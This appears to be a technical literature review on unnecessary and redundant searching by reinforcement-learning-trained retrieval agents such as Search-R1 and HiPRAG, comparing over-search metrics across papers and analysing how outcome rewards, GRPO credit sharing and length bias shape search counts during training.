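An agent can search on every question it could answer without searching and still have a low step-level ratio, because most of its searches are on other questions. On TriviaQA, for example, the untrained model answers 55.7% of questions without search, and HiPRAG makes 2.04 searches per question. If HiPRAG made one needless search on each question the untrained model can answer, the step-level ratio would be 0.557 / 2.04, or 27%, compared with the measured 30.8%.

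HiPRAG searched on every question whose answer it already knew in all seven datasets, yet its step-level ratio ranged from 4.2% to 36.9%. The ratio therefore depends heavily on how much the model knows about the subject. A larger model with the same search habits would have a higher ratio because it knows more.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same calculation predicts about 11% for HiPRAG, well above the measured 4.2%. The model apparently gets many of these questions right without being able to answer any of the queries it sends. Lucky guesses would explain this, since many of the dataset's questions are comparisons between two people or films. So the question-level ratio for this dataset probably includes many questions whose answers the model didn't know.

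An agent can have a lower ratio than another and still make more needless searches. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Tang and colleagues trained themselves with GRPO and an outcome reward had a ratio of 15.4%, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1, but it made 2.94 searches per question, compared with 1.25. Multiplying the search count by the ratio for each dataset and averaging the results gives about 0.42 needless searches per question for their agent and 0.23 for Search-R1.

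### Why HiPRAG scores 2.3% in one paper and 19.5% in another

Tang and colleagues' figure of 100% for HiPRAG is compatible with the original 2.3% from Wu and colleagues, because Tang and colleagues counted questions, while Wu and colleagues counted searches. The 100% figure also fits one of the original results, in which a 3-billion-parameter HiPRAG agent averaged between 1.01 and 1.02 searches per question on the three single-fact datasets, close to the average for an agent that always searched once.

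A small part of the gap between the step-level figures, 2.3% and 19.5%, comes from averaging. Tang and colleagues weight all seven datasets equally, while *HiPRAG* does not. With equal weights, HiPRAG's 2.3% becomes 2.7%.

The tests explain more of the difference because their judges receive different instructions. HiPRAG's judge receives only the two statements it compares, while Tang and colleagues' judge also receives the query and checks whether both responses give the same core answer. If one response says only that a singer was born in Kent and the other adds the year and the singer's career, HiPRAG's judge may reject the match and Tang and colleagues' judge may accept it.

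HiPRAG's results on TriviaQA suggest that its test misses many unnecessary searches. The 3-billion-parameter agent made 1.01 searches per question, and the test classed 11.0% of them as over-search. But Tang and colleagues found that the untrained model of this size answers 44.9% of TriviaQA questions unaided. The agent may have skipped search on nearly all of those questions and averaged almost two searches on each of the others, but it seems more likely that the test missed most of the unnecessary searches.

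Agents trained without HiPRAG's bonus give a rough idea of how much the choice of test affects the scores. With equal weights, Wu and colleagues' GRPO agent without the bonus scored 4.5% on HiPRAG's test, while Tang and colleagues' outcome-only GRPO agent, built from the same starting model, scored 15.4% on theirs. If the tests accounted for all of this 3.4-fold difference, HiPRAG's 2.7% would become about 9% on Tang and colleagues' test, still leaving about half of the 19.5% unexplained. The estimate is uncertain because the two agents also had different prompts and rewards, and because a comparable PPO agent scored 10.8% on HiPRAG's test, which would imply that the choice of test has a much smaller effect.

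The rest of the gap probably comes from the agent or its prompt, and the prompt is the more likely cause. Tang and colleagues don't identify the HiPRAG checkpoint (the saved version of the model) that they tested, but it seems to have worked properly, since HiPRAG's accuracy was about seven points higher than Search-R1's in both papers. HiPRAG was trained with its own step format, whose instructions explicitly allow steps without a search. The only search prompt that Tang and colleagues print is modelled on Search-R1's and, like it, allows unlimited searches. If they also used this prompt for HiPRAG, they removed the format in which the agent had learned to answer without searching. They don't specify which prompt HiPRAG received, so this is a guess. Running the same checkpoint with both prompts on both tests would settle it.

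HiPRAG's headline claim, a reduction from over 27% to 2.3%, also compares results from different tests. The 27% is *Search Wisely*'s figure for Search-R1, and that figure includes redundant searches. On HiPRAG's own test, the reported average for the 7-billion-parameter agent trained with GRPO was 5.2% without the bonus and 2.3% with it.

### Search-R1's search counts disagree too

Published search counts for Search-R1 also differ by a factor of about two. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) gives an independent count for an official 7-billion-parameter checkpoint.

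| Source | Search-R1 agent | Searches per question, HotpotQA | Average of seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, *HiPRAG* | 3B, instruction-tuned, PPO | 2.78 | 2.45 |
| Tang and colleagues | 3B, instruction-tuned, checkpoint not named | 1.53 | 1.47 |
| Tang and colleagues | 7B, instruction-tuned, checkpoint not named | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| Luo | 7B, official PPO checkpoint, version 0.2 | 2.60 | not measured |

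The hop comparison in *Search Wisely* supports the higher counts. On MuSiQue, Search-R1 searched more times than the question had hops on 51.2% of questions, and exactly as many times on 40.0%. Every MuSiQue question has at least two hops, so the first group took at least three searches each and the second at least two, which puts the overall average at 2.3 or more. Tang and colleagues counted an average of 1.38 on the same dataset.

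The counts most likely differ because the researchers tested different checkpoints. "Search-R1" covers several released versions, trained with different algorithms from different starting models. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the counts differ even between 3-billion-parameter agents. Nor does the search limit, since Tang and colleagues allowed five searches per question while Luo allowed only four. The 7-billion-parameter agent that Tang and colleagues tested usually searched once and then answered, even on multi-hop questions. Their figures of 82.8% and 18.9% describe that agent and may not apply to other versions.

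The choice of checkpoint can reverse which of two agents searches more. At 3 billion parameters, Wu and colleagues found that HiPRAG searched less than Search-R1 (1.75 against 2.45 searches per question), while Tang and colleagues found that it searched more (1.89 against 1.47). Most of the disagreement comes from Search-R1's count, since HiPRAG's is similar in both papers.

### Independent measurements of Search-R1

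*AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an official 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 checkpoint on the same seven datasets. The agent searched on every question. When instructed to answer from memory, it got 27.6% of the questions right on average. A separate model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine also averaged 27.6%, so learning to search doesn't seem to have damaged the agent's memory.

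Lin and colleagues found nearly the same behavior in smaller agents that they trained with Search-R1's method. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen agent searched on practically every question it could have answered unaided, and a Llama agent of the same size searched on 98.9% of them. Tang and colleagues used only an outcome reward to train agents built on three Qwen models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and all of them searched on 100% of such questions. Search-R1's 82.8% therefore looks low for agents trained with an outcome reward.

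Luo measured something closer to the *Search Wisely* rate. Before each search, Luo used a separate prompt to get an answer based only on the question and the passages retrieved so far, without affecting the agent's trajectory. On 200 HotpotQA questions, the agent made 143 of its 523 searches (27.3%) when this answer was already correct. At least one such search occurred on 70 of the 200 questions, and on 294 of another 800 that Luo used for a later test.

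Luo's figures also help separate unnecessary from redundant searches. The model's answer was correct before any search on 37 of the 200 questions (18.5%). If the agent searched on all 37, as Lin and colleagues' result suggests, then 37 of the 143 searches were first searches on questions the model could already answer. The other 106 would have come later in the trajectory, so most of the waste on this dataset would have come from the agent failing to stop searching.

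Luo's 27.3% is close to the 27.7% in *Search Wisely*, and both tests count redundant as well as unnecessary searches. The match is partly coincidence, because Luo's test required a correct answer and the one in *Search Wisely* did not. Tang and colleagues' step-level ratio, which tests only memory, averages 14.4% for Search-R1 on the four multi-hop datasets. A lower figure is expected because the ratio leaves out redundant searches, although the difference in checkpoints may also contribute.

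### Larger and differently trained models

Wu and colleagues, in *Search Wisely*, and Lin and colleagues both say they didn't study models above 7 billion parameters because their computing resources were limited. The available evidence on larger models comes from systems trained in other ways.

*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested commercial models on questions they could answer from memory and questions they could not. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on only 2 of the 200 questions in the first group, but on 90 to 92% of those in the second. Mistral Small never searched on the first group, but it also searched on only 20% of the second, so it avoided unnecessary searches mainly by rarely searching at all. These results show that a model with a search tool won't necessarily use it on every question. But the first group was easy, since the models answered 98.5 to 99.5%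 of it correctly without search. Search-R1's datasets contain many questions that a small model answers correctly only some of the time, which makes it harder to know when to trust memory.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie and colleagues also studied models outside the Search-R1 family. They cut off each model's searches at different points and found the fewest searches, possibly zero, that still led to the correct answer. The models averaged 0.620 searches when 0.364 would have been enough. They report this as 70.5% over-search because they divide the excess by the number of searches needed. Dividing it by the number of searches made, as the other papers do, gives about 41%.

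*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested frontier models on four search benchmarks without any tools. Depending on the model and benchmark, they answered 20.4% to 62.0% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, with an average of 38.9%. Large agents therefore have many chances to search unnecessarily, even on tests meant to require search. These results don't show how often they do so, and one correct answer in four attempts is weak evidence that a model knows the answer.

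### The missing comparison with untrained models

None of these rates shows that reinforcement learning caused the over-search. An untrained model might search just as much if given the same search engine and a prompt allowing unlimited searches, but the comparisons above don't include such a model. Tang and colleagues' untrained baseline has no search engine, so it shows what the model can answer without searching but not how it would search.

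Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the closest alternative in their data. It starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the fine-tuned agent searched on 52.5% of the questions it could answer from memory, compared with 82.8% for Search-R1 and 100% for their own outcome-only agent. So a model of this size can learn to skip many unnecessary searches. But the fine-tuning data includes correct answers given without search, which directly teach the model not to search. The difference could mean that fine-tuning reduced the model's existing habit of searching, that reinforcement learning strengthened it, or both.

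To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the same over-search test on the same model before and after training, with the same prompt and search engine. They would also have to track which questions the model can answer from memory at each point, because if training teaches the model new facts, its over-search rate can rise even when it sends the same queries.

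## How does needless searching change during training?

Small agents trained with an outcome reward usually search more as training goes on. In the two runs where researchers tracked redundant searches, the share of searches that were redundant also grew, although in one run it was already close to half before reinforcement learning began. Deep-research agents often search less as they train. Nearly all of these trends come from single training runs.

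### Search-R1 learns to search more

Jin and colleagues tracked one version of Search-R1, built on a 7-billion-parameter base model, over 500 training steps. Each step is one batch of attempts followed by updates to the model. For the first 100 steps, responses became sharply shorter while the reward rose slightly. They attribute the shortening to the model dropping filler words. After that, length and reward both rose substantially, and length eventually levelled off. Response length includes the retrieved passages, so more searching makes responses longer. They also measured the number of valid searches, which rose during training.

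Other groups also found that agents searched more as training went on. Sun and colleagues trained Search-R1 and StepSearch as baselines for their own method, and both agents made few searches per question early in training and substantially more later. In the first stage of SAAS, Tang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with only an outcome reward. Its search count rose along with its accuracy, to about two searches per question.

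A rising count of valid searches doesn't by itself show waste. "Valid" presumably means that the software can run the search, and base models often get the format wrong at first, so some of the rise may come from the model learning to write queries properly. Many of the new searches may also be necessary. If a model learns to look up both facts in a two-hop question instead of guessing the answer, it goes from zero searches to two without wasting any. To tell whether waste is growing, researchers have to separate useful from needless searches at several points in training.

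### The SAAS experiment: redundant searches approach 50%

Tang and colleagues attempted this in a preliminary experiment for SAAS. They trained an agent with an outcome reward and plotted two curves:

- The share of trajectories with no search fell steadily and was nearly zero by step 50.
- The share of searches made after the agent had already retrieved sufficient evidence rose throughout training and eventually approached 50%.

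The paper doesn't identify the model or training data for this preliminary run. The run may have used the same settings as the main experiments: Qwen models, questions from NQ and HotpotQA, a reward for word overlap with the reference answer, and a limit of five searches.

The first curve is easy to interpret because it measures only whether the agent searched. By step 50 the agent was searching on almost every question, including any it could have answered from memory. This agrees with the 100% question-level ratio that Tang and colleagues measured for their outcome-only agents after training.

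The second curve depends on how sufficient evidence was identified, which the paper doesn't explain. Possible methods include checking whether the retrieved passages contained the reference answer, asking a language model to judge, and comparing each attempt with the shortest successful one. These methods would give different percentages.

The 50% figure is also surprisingly high. The first search in a trajectory can't be redundant, because the agent hasn't retrieved anything yet. If every trajectory contains at least one search and the average is n, the redundant share can't exceed (n − 1)/n. At two searches per question, the average for the 3-billion-parameter agent, the maximum is 50%. The agent would reach that maximum only if the first search supplied all the evidence whenever it searched again, which isn't plausible for HotpotQA. The 7-billion-parameter outcome-only agent averaged about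 2.7 searches on the NQ and HotpotQA test questions, which raises the maximum to 63%. So the preliminary run probably either averaged more than two searches per question or used a lenient test of whether the agent already had enough evidence.

The same limit helps explain why the curve rises. An agent that searches once per question can't make redundant searches, so some increase in them is likely whenever an agent learns to search several times.

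Finished agents had much lower step-level ratios, at 18.9% for Search-R1 and 13.3% to 15.6% for Tang and colleagues' outcome-only agents. These figures don't contradict the 50%, because the step-level ratio measures unnecessary searches, not redundant ones. Luo's test of a finished Search-R1 agent is a closer comparison. On HotpotQA, roughly 20% of its searches were second or later searches made when it could already answer correctly. This is still far below 50%, but the agent was different and Luo's test required a correct answer.

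### An untrained model already searches redundantly

*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before training and after 300, 600 and 900 steps of training with Search-R1's method. The test before training gives a baseline for redundant searching without reinforcement learning, which the SAAS curves lack. At each point, the model attempted 100 questions from each of the seven standard datasets, with five attempts per question.

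They divided each trajectory at the first search that returned a passage containing the reference answer. They counted searches up to and including that one as useful and later searches as redundant. They then measured how many tokens the agent wrote in each group, rather than the number of searches. The table, calculated from their token counts, shows the redundant share of search text in trajectories where the agent retrieved the answer.

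| Outcome of the trajectory | Untrained | Step 300 | Step 600 | Step 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 46.6% | 42.0% | 53.6% | 52.3% |
| Wrong answer | 47.4% | 53.5% | 56.9% | 61.6% |
| All, including those that ran out of turns | 47.3% | 47.2% | 54.8% | 56.5% |

Redundant searches already made up nearly half of this model's search text before reinforcement learning, and 900 training steps raised that share by about nine percentage points.

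The amount of redundant text hardly changed overall. It fell from about 208,000 tokens before training to 112,000 at step 300, then climbed back to 215,000 by step 900. Text for useful searches also fell by almost half at first, from 232,000 tokens before training, but recovered only to 165,000 by the end. The redundant share therefore rose mainly because the agent wrote less for useful searches. It may have made fewer of them or reasoned less before each one, but it's not possible to tell which from token counts.

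The method has two other weaknesses. It counts badly formatted searches as redundant, and an untrained model probably produces more of them, so the true increase may be larger than the table shows. It also treats any passage containing the answer as sufficient evidence. On a multi-hop question whose answer is a city, that city may appear in a passage before the agent knows which person the question is about, and the method would wrongly count a later search to identify that person as redundant.

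### Repeated searches can become rarer

Training can reduce repetition even if redundancy grows. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with four methods. To compare each trained agent's queries with the untrained model's, they gave the untrained model the same history at every search in the agent's trajectory and asked it for the next query. They then measured how much the retrieved documents overlapped with those from earlier searches.

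| Training method | Overlap, untrained model's queries | Overlap, trained agent's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (outcome reward only) | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| GiGPO | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| IGPO | 36.0% | 40.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | 8.7% | 26.5% |

Search-R1's training nearly halved the overlap, while the three methods that assign credit to individual steps increased it. The untrained figures differ because each trained agent produced different histories. The drop in overlap doesn't conflict with the growth in redundant searching, because an agent can keep retrieving new documents after it has found the answer. The test also doesn't measure when the untrained model would have stopped searching, because Zhao and colleagues always asked it for another query.

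Similarly, when *ModalSearcher* (2026) trained an agent that searches for both text and images, repeated searches per trajectory declined overall across 110 steps of reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that training reduces redundant searching, but it counted only repeated searches. In contrast, *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (2026) states in its review of earlier work that agents send more repetitive queries as outcome-only training progresses. Zhao and colleagues' comparison is evidence against this as a general rule.

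### The search boundary moves

Tang and colleagues found that the share of questions the model could answer from memory also rose during training, from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. An agent that searches on every question would therefore search unnecessarily on almost twice as many questions at step 300 as at step 100.

Any permanent label of "needs search" will go out of date as the model trains. Out of 1,000 questions, the model could answer 127 without search at step 100 and 243 at step 300. At least 116 questions, nearly half of those it could answer unaided at step 300, had therefore stopped needing a search since step 100. A reward based on the old labels would still treat searches on them as necessary. SAAS avoids this by retesting the model during training.

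The model may have become better at recalling what it already knew, or at giving answers in the expected form, without learning any new facts. In the original Search-R1 experiments, reinforcement learning without a search engine produced a gain of similar size. The model is less likely to have memorised the answers to repeated training questions. If the preliminary run followed the main settings, the model trained on each question only once, and a single pass through the roughly 170,000 questions in batches of 512 takes about 330 steps.

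It is also unclear which run the boundary figures describe. Tang and colleagues plot them beside a run that penalised every search, and an agent penalised for searching gets more practice at answering from memory. The shift could be smaller in ordinary training that rewards only the outcome.

Liu and colleagues found mixed evidence that agents rely more on memory after training. After Search-R1 training, the share of correct answers backed by a retrieved passage fell from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue and from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle. But Bamboogle is very small, and the average over all seven datasets rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

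### Runs in which agents search less

Several larger agents made fewer searches as training proceeded. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) describes a medical deep-research agent trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The agent was tested on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions. After reinforcement learning, the average number of tool calls on correctly answered questions fell from 28.1 to 24.0 on one version and from 40.0 to 37.1 on the other, while accuracy rose by about two points on each. This is consistent with less waste, but the averages before and after cover different questions, because the agent didn't answer the same set correctly each time.

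In other runs, the agent seems to have cut useful searches. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that an agent trained with ordinary GRPO made fewer tool calls early in training, as it learned to avoid overlong trajectories, then slightly more, then fewer again. The finished agent cited fewer web pages than the version trained only by imitation, and case studies show it settling on answers without checking all the conditions in the question. *EG-GRPO* (2026) also reports that tool calls fell sharply under ordinary GRPO, while the agent struggled to increase the share of the necessary evidence it found. The number of tool calls is therefore a poor measure of waste, whether it rises or falls.

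Whether the number of searches rises or falls during training may depend largely on where the agent starts. Search-R1's base model has to learn to use a search engine at all, so its count has plenty of room to rise. An agent that has imitated long expert trajectories may start with more searches than fit in its memory, and trajectories that run out of space receive no reward.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some agents that already search heavily go on to search more. *VGR-Searcher* (2026) trained an agent to answer questions involving images. Average tool calls per trajectory rose from 143.4 in the first ten of its 77 training updates to 174.7 in the last ten, while average reward rose from 0.432 to 0.603. Image searches stayed at about 20 per trajectory, so the increase came from other tools. The paper doesn't separate useful calls from needless ones.

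### Effects of the search engine, model, data and search limit

The quality of the search engine can reverse the trend. In the follow-up study by Jin and colleagues, an agent trained with random passages soon stopped searching, while one trained with a keyword-based engine gradually searched more. They attribute the increase to the agent retrying after poor results. With Search-R1's usual engine, which matches passages by meaning, the agent searched a moderate amount and reached the highest accuracy (43.0%, against 35.2% with the keyword engine). Many of the keyword agent's extra searches were probably attempts to find evidence it still lacked.

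The starting model affects how quickly searching develops. Jin and colleagues compared the general-purpose Qwen model with a model of the same size specialised for reasoning. The reasoning model rarely searched at first, apparently because it was worse at following the required format. It learned slowly with PPO, and its training collapsed with GRPO. The final number of searches seems to vary less. Zhao and colleagues ran Search-R1's method with five combinations of model and query format, and all five agents averaged between 1.7 and 2.1 searches per question.

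The search limit had a much larger effect. Those five agents could make up to four searches. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit to 32 for the Qwen3 model, the Search-R1 agent averaged about eight searches per question, and its accuracy was about 5% lower, which they attribute to unstable training over long trajectories. They say that questions of this kind can almost always be answered within eight searches, so many of the additional searches were probably needless, although they didn't classify them. The limit of four may therefore have kept the search count from rising further in the original Search-R1 run.

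The effect of the training data is less clear. Multi-hop questions take more searches, so a batch with more of them will show a higher search count even if the agent hasn't changed. For example, Tang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agent, trained with outcome-only rewards, averaged 1.87 searches on TriviaQA and 2.88 on the multi-hop dataset MuSiQue. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of distinct training questions from 9,000 to 45,000 while keeping the amount of training roughly constant. More distinct questions made training more stable but didn't improve the best accuracy, and they don't discuss the effect on search counts.

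They also found that some training questions can't teach an agent when searching is useful. For 3,321 of their 9,000 questions, the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents. The Search-R1 agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, in many cases probably from memory or by guessing. Any searches in those correct attempts earned full reward even if they contributed nothing.

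### How many runs support each trend

The table counts separate training runs. It leaves out the follow-up study's run with the usual search engine because that run's accuracy is so close to the original Search-R1 result that the two may be the same run.

| Trend during training | Runs showing it | Runs showing the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| More searches or tool calls | 6: Search-R1, its keyword-engine variant, Sun and colleagues' two comparison runs, the first stage of SAAS, *VGR-Searcher* | 4: Search-R1 with random passages, *QuarkMedSearch*, ordinary GRPO in *Chaining the Evidence* and in *EG-GRPO* |
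| Larger share of redundant searching | 2: the SAAS preliminary run, Liu and colleagues' Search-R1 run | None |
| Less repetition | 2: Zhao and colleagues' Search-R1 run, *ModalSearcher* | 3: Zhao and colleagues' GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO runs |
| More questions answerable without search | 1: SAAS | None |

The runs differ in model, reward and search tools, so the totals combine results that aren't directly comparable. None of the groups reports repeating an outcome-only run with different random seeds to see how much these search measures vary. The nine-point rise in Liu and colleagues' data could therefore be partly due to chance, especially since the redundant share for correct answers fell before it rose.

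## Why does rewarding only correct answers lead to extra searches?

An outcome reward encourages redundant searches indirectly. It doesn't penalise them, it credits them along with the searches that found the answer, and it gives the agent no reason to answer from memory when searching works just as well. Researchers have suggested several further causes, including the training formula and the model's poor estimates of which questions it can answer without searching, but few experiments change one cause while holding the others fixed. The most informative experiment compared three training algorithms with the same reward, prompt and data. Agents trained with one algorithm made almost twice as many searches on single-fact questions as those trained with the other two, with no gain in accuracy.

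### Redundant searches share the credit

Suppose a model attempts a question five times during GRPO training. In three attempts it searches and gets the right answer, and in the other two it answers from memory and gets it wrong. Suppose also that the first search always returns enough evidence.

| Attempt | Searches | Redundant searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.82 |
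| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.82 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.22 |

The advantages are the same as in the earlier example with three correct answers out of five. Training raises the probability of all six searches in the correct attempts, although three of them were redundant. Attempt A was the most efficient, but it gets no more credit than attempt C.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *KnowGPO* that a single final reward can't reveal which actions were useful, redundant or harmful. *PiCA* (2026) lists redundant queries among the steps that wrongly receive a high reward. *ABSeeker* (2026) notes the opposite error, in which a useful search gets no positive signal because the attempt ends in a wrong answer. All three papers use the problem to motivate new training methods, but none of these statements is a test of whether sharing one reward across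 all steps causes extra searches.

Shared credit alone doesn't explain a steady rise in redundant searches, so something else must also favour searching. After the first search in the example, one attempt stops and two continue, and all three get +0.82. Training therefore reinforces both stopping and continuing. If continuing is the likelier choice, it is reinforced more often, but each reinforcement changes the model less because the choice was already likely. On average these two effects cancel out, and the tendency to continue drifts at random.

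The push towards extra searches may come from the first decision in the attempt, where searching gets +0.82 and answering immediately gets −1.22. This strongly favours searching. Some of that push may plausibly carry over to the point where the agent should stop, because the model uses the same weights for every decision and begins every search with the same tag, but this hasn't been tested.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw a different kind of useless output grow in a similar way in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* When they retrained Search-R1 with its original prompt, the model produced more and more meaningless reasoning tags late in training until its performance collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags had a correlation of 0.43 with reward, compared with about zero in a stable run. They suggest that the model wrongly received credit for the tags. Ten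 steps are weak evidence for this explanation, but the case shows that useless text can increase under an outcome reward.

Shared credit can also discourage redundant searches if attempts with many searches fail more often. Xu and colleagues found that Search-R1's accuracy fell as the amount of retrieved text rose, but harder questions probably lead to both more searches and more mistakes. GRPO compares only attempts at the same question, and this finding doesn't show whether the attempts with more searches at a given question fail more often.

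There is better evidence that the lack of a search penalty matters, because agents search less when each search is penalized. However, Tang and colleagues found that a fixed penalty also suppressed searches the agent needed. Giving credit for individual steps doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, three methods that do this increased the overlap between retrieved documents.

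### Nothing protects answering from memory

If the model already knows the answer to a question, it answers correctly in all five attempts, whether or not it searches. The rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the question gives no training signal under GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one remedy, NGRPO, which adds an imaginary attempt with the maximum reward to each group. This restores a signal when every real attempt is wrong, but not when every attempt is right, because the imaginary attempt then has the same reward as the others.

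The reward therefore does not encourage answering from memory on questions where memory is reliable. Jin and colleagues include a penalty in Search-R1's training objective for moving too far from the starting model, which offers some protection. But the penalty applies to all the model's behaviour, whether or not it knows the answer.

Under GRPO, even a slight preference for searching would break this tie decisively. Xu and colleagues tested a reward that subtracts 0.1 if the agent doesn't search, which they added to stop training from collapsing. With that reward, a correct answer scores 1 with a search and 0.9 without one. If GRPO used it on a known question, and three attempts searched while two did not, the advantages would again be +0.82 and −1.22, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale. (Xu and colleagues used other algorithms with this reward, so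 their own agents didn't get these exact values.)

The model learns to search on questions it can't answer from memory. Because it uses the same weights for every question, this habit could spread to easy questions if nothing in training keeps the model answering those from memory. This is an inference, but it fits the SAAS training curve, in which attempts without a search almost disappeared by step 50. If that run used each question only once, as the main experiments seem to have done, the agent can't have learned the habit separately for each question. Lin and colleagues found that Search-R1 searched on every question in seven datasets, though it was trained on only two of them, so the habit clearly transfers to new questions.

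The extra searches may come from "known" questions rather than hard ones, because many known questions are ones the model only usually gets right. Suppose that in a group of five attempts at the same question, two search and are both correct, while three answer from memory and two of those are correct. The four correct attempts each get an advantage of +0.5, and the wrong one gets −2. The attempts that searched average +0.5 and those from memory average −0.33, so training favours searching even though two of the three answers from memory were right. A model that is right 80% of the time from memory has only a 33% chance of being right five times in a row, so groups that include a wrong answer would be common.

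To distinguish between these two explanations, researchers could train an agent only on questions the model never answers correctly from memory, then test it on questions it always answers correctly from memory. If it searched on those too, the habit must have spread from the hard questions.

### GRPO's length bias cuts both ways

GRPO also treats long and short attempts differently. In Search-R1's version, the training loss for each attempt is an average over the tokens the model wrote, leaving out the retrieved text. Each token therefore gets a push proportional to

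Aᵢ / Lᵢ,

where Aᵢ is the attempt's advantage and Lᵢ is the number of tokens the model wrote. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) explains the consequence. Among correct attempts, tokens in short ones get a stronger push upwards, which encourages brevity. Among wrong attempts, tokens in long ones get a weaker push downwards, which encourages long failures. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) credits this analysis to Liu and others, who proposed a corrected version called Dr. GRPO. The correction removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation.

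To apply this to the five attempts above, suppose the model writes 60 tokens for each search and 40 for the final answer. The last column is each attempt's advantage divided by its length in tokens, multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

| Attempt | Tokens written | Push per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 search | 100 | +8.2 |
| Correct, 2 searches | 160 | +5.1 |
| Correct, 3 searches | 220 | +3.7 |
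| Wrong, no search | 40 | −30.6 |

Here the length bias favours one search, because it strongly discourages answering immediately and gives a larger reward for stopping after one search than for continuing. If the two wrong attempts had made three searches each, their tokens would have received only −5.6, so training would have done less to discourage long, unsuccessful searching.

The direction of the bias should therefore depend on how often the agent succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions, which produce more wrong attempts, push a model towards longer responses until it can solve most of those questions. Search-R1's accuracy stayed below 50% on both of its training datasets, so by this argument the bias would favour longer attempts.

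Researchers disagree about how much this bias matters. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO because the contributions from right and wrong attempts roughly balance. They roughly balance in the example, where three advantages of +0.82 offset two of −1.22. In experiments on text without searches, *RL in Name Only?* found that a model produced longer outputs when trained on both right and wrong responses than when trained only on right ones. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones in a small model trained with GRPO's averaging. The bias could produce this pattern, but so could hard questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeated one of its experiments with the corrected formula and found the same trends in performance.

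These results are about the length of the model's reasoning, so they don't show that the bias changes the number of searches. Training two search agents that differ only in whether the loss is divided by length would test this directly.

### Same reward, different algorithm, twice the searches

Xu and colleagues compared three agents, trained with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is an older, simpler algorithm that uses the reward directly, without a second model or a comparison group. All three agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model, exact-match reward, prompt, training data and search engine.

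| Algorithm | Searches, single-fact | Accuracy, single-fact | Searches, multi-hop | Accuracy, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.96 | 52.0% | 1.98 | 34.8% |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 51.2% | 1.84 | 35.5% |
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 52.0% | 1.68 | 35.4% |

The PPO agent made about two searches per question, regardless of the question type. On single-fact questions it did no better than the REINFORCE agent, so most of its second searches there were probably redundant. The other two agents searched about once on single-fact questions and more often on multi-hop ones. An outcome reward therefore allows a redundant second search but doesn't always lead to one.

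All three agents averaged at least one search per question on single-fact datasets, even though the model could have answered many of the questions from memory. So the choice of algorithm affected redundant searches much more than unnecessary first ones. REINFORCE has no comparison group, so it still credits a correct answer from memory when every other attempt is also correct, yet its agent searched about once per question. GRPO's zero advantages on known questions therefore can't be the only reason agents stop using memory.

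Xu and colleagues attribute PPO's extra searches to its second model, which predicts the expected reward. They argue that this model is hard to train with so little feedback, and that its errors leave redundant searches unpenalised. They didn't test this explanation, and it is incomplete. Even an accurate prediction wouldn't penalise a redundant search, because the expected reward is the same before and after it. Errors could explain a second search only if they made searching again look better than stopping. Alternatively, the PPO agent may have settled on two searches by chance early in training, with nothing to push it back to one.

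The result may also not apply to other settings. With a 3-billion-parameter model, all three algorithms produced agents that searched exactly once on every question. GRPO doesn't always keep the number of searches low, since the 7-billion-parameter agent that Tang and colleagues trained with GRPO and an outcome reward averaged 2.94 searches. Xu and colleagues appear to report one run per algorithm, and they say that GRPO training often collapsed.

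### Does the model know what it knows?

In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues suggest that agents search badly because they are unsure of their own knowledge. They tested four versions of Search-R1 with 3 billion parameters and sampled five responses to each question. They grouped the responses into higher and lower confidence, measured as the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its search queries. Each table cell gives the percentage of correct answers in the higher-confidence group, followed by the lower-confidence group. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

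| Agent | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, PPO | 18.4 / 16.8 | 9.6 / 9.6 | 15.2 / 11.4 | 3.8 / 3.8 |
| Base model, GRPO | 24.9 / 23.4 | 11.2 / 10.4 | 32.7 / 28.9 | 8.5 / 5.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, PPO | 33.3 / 29.7 | 25.0 / 25.0 | 26.2 / 26.2 | 13.8 / 11.6 |
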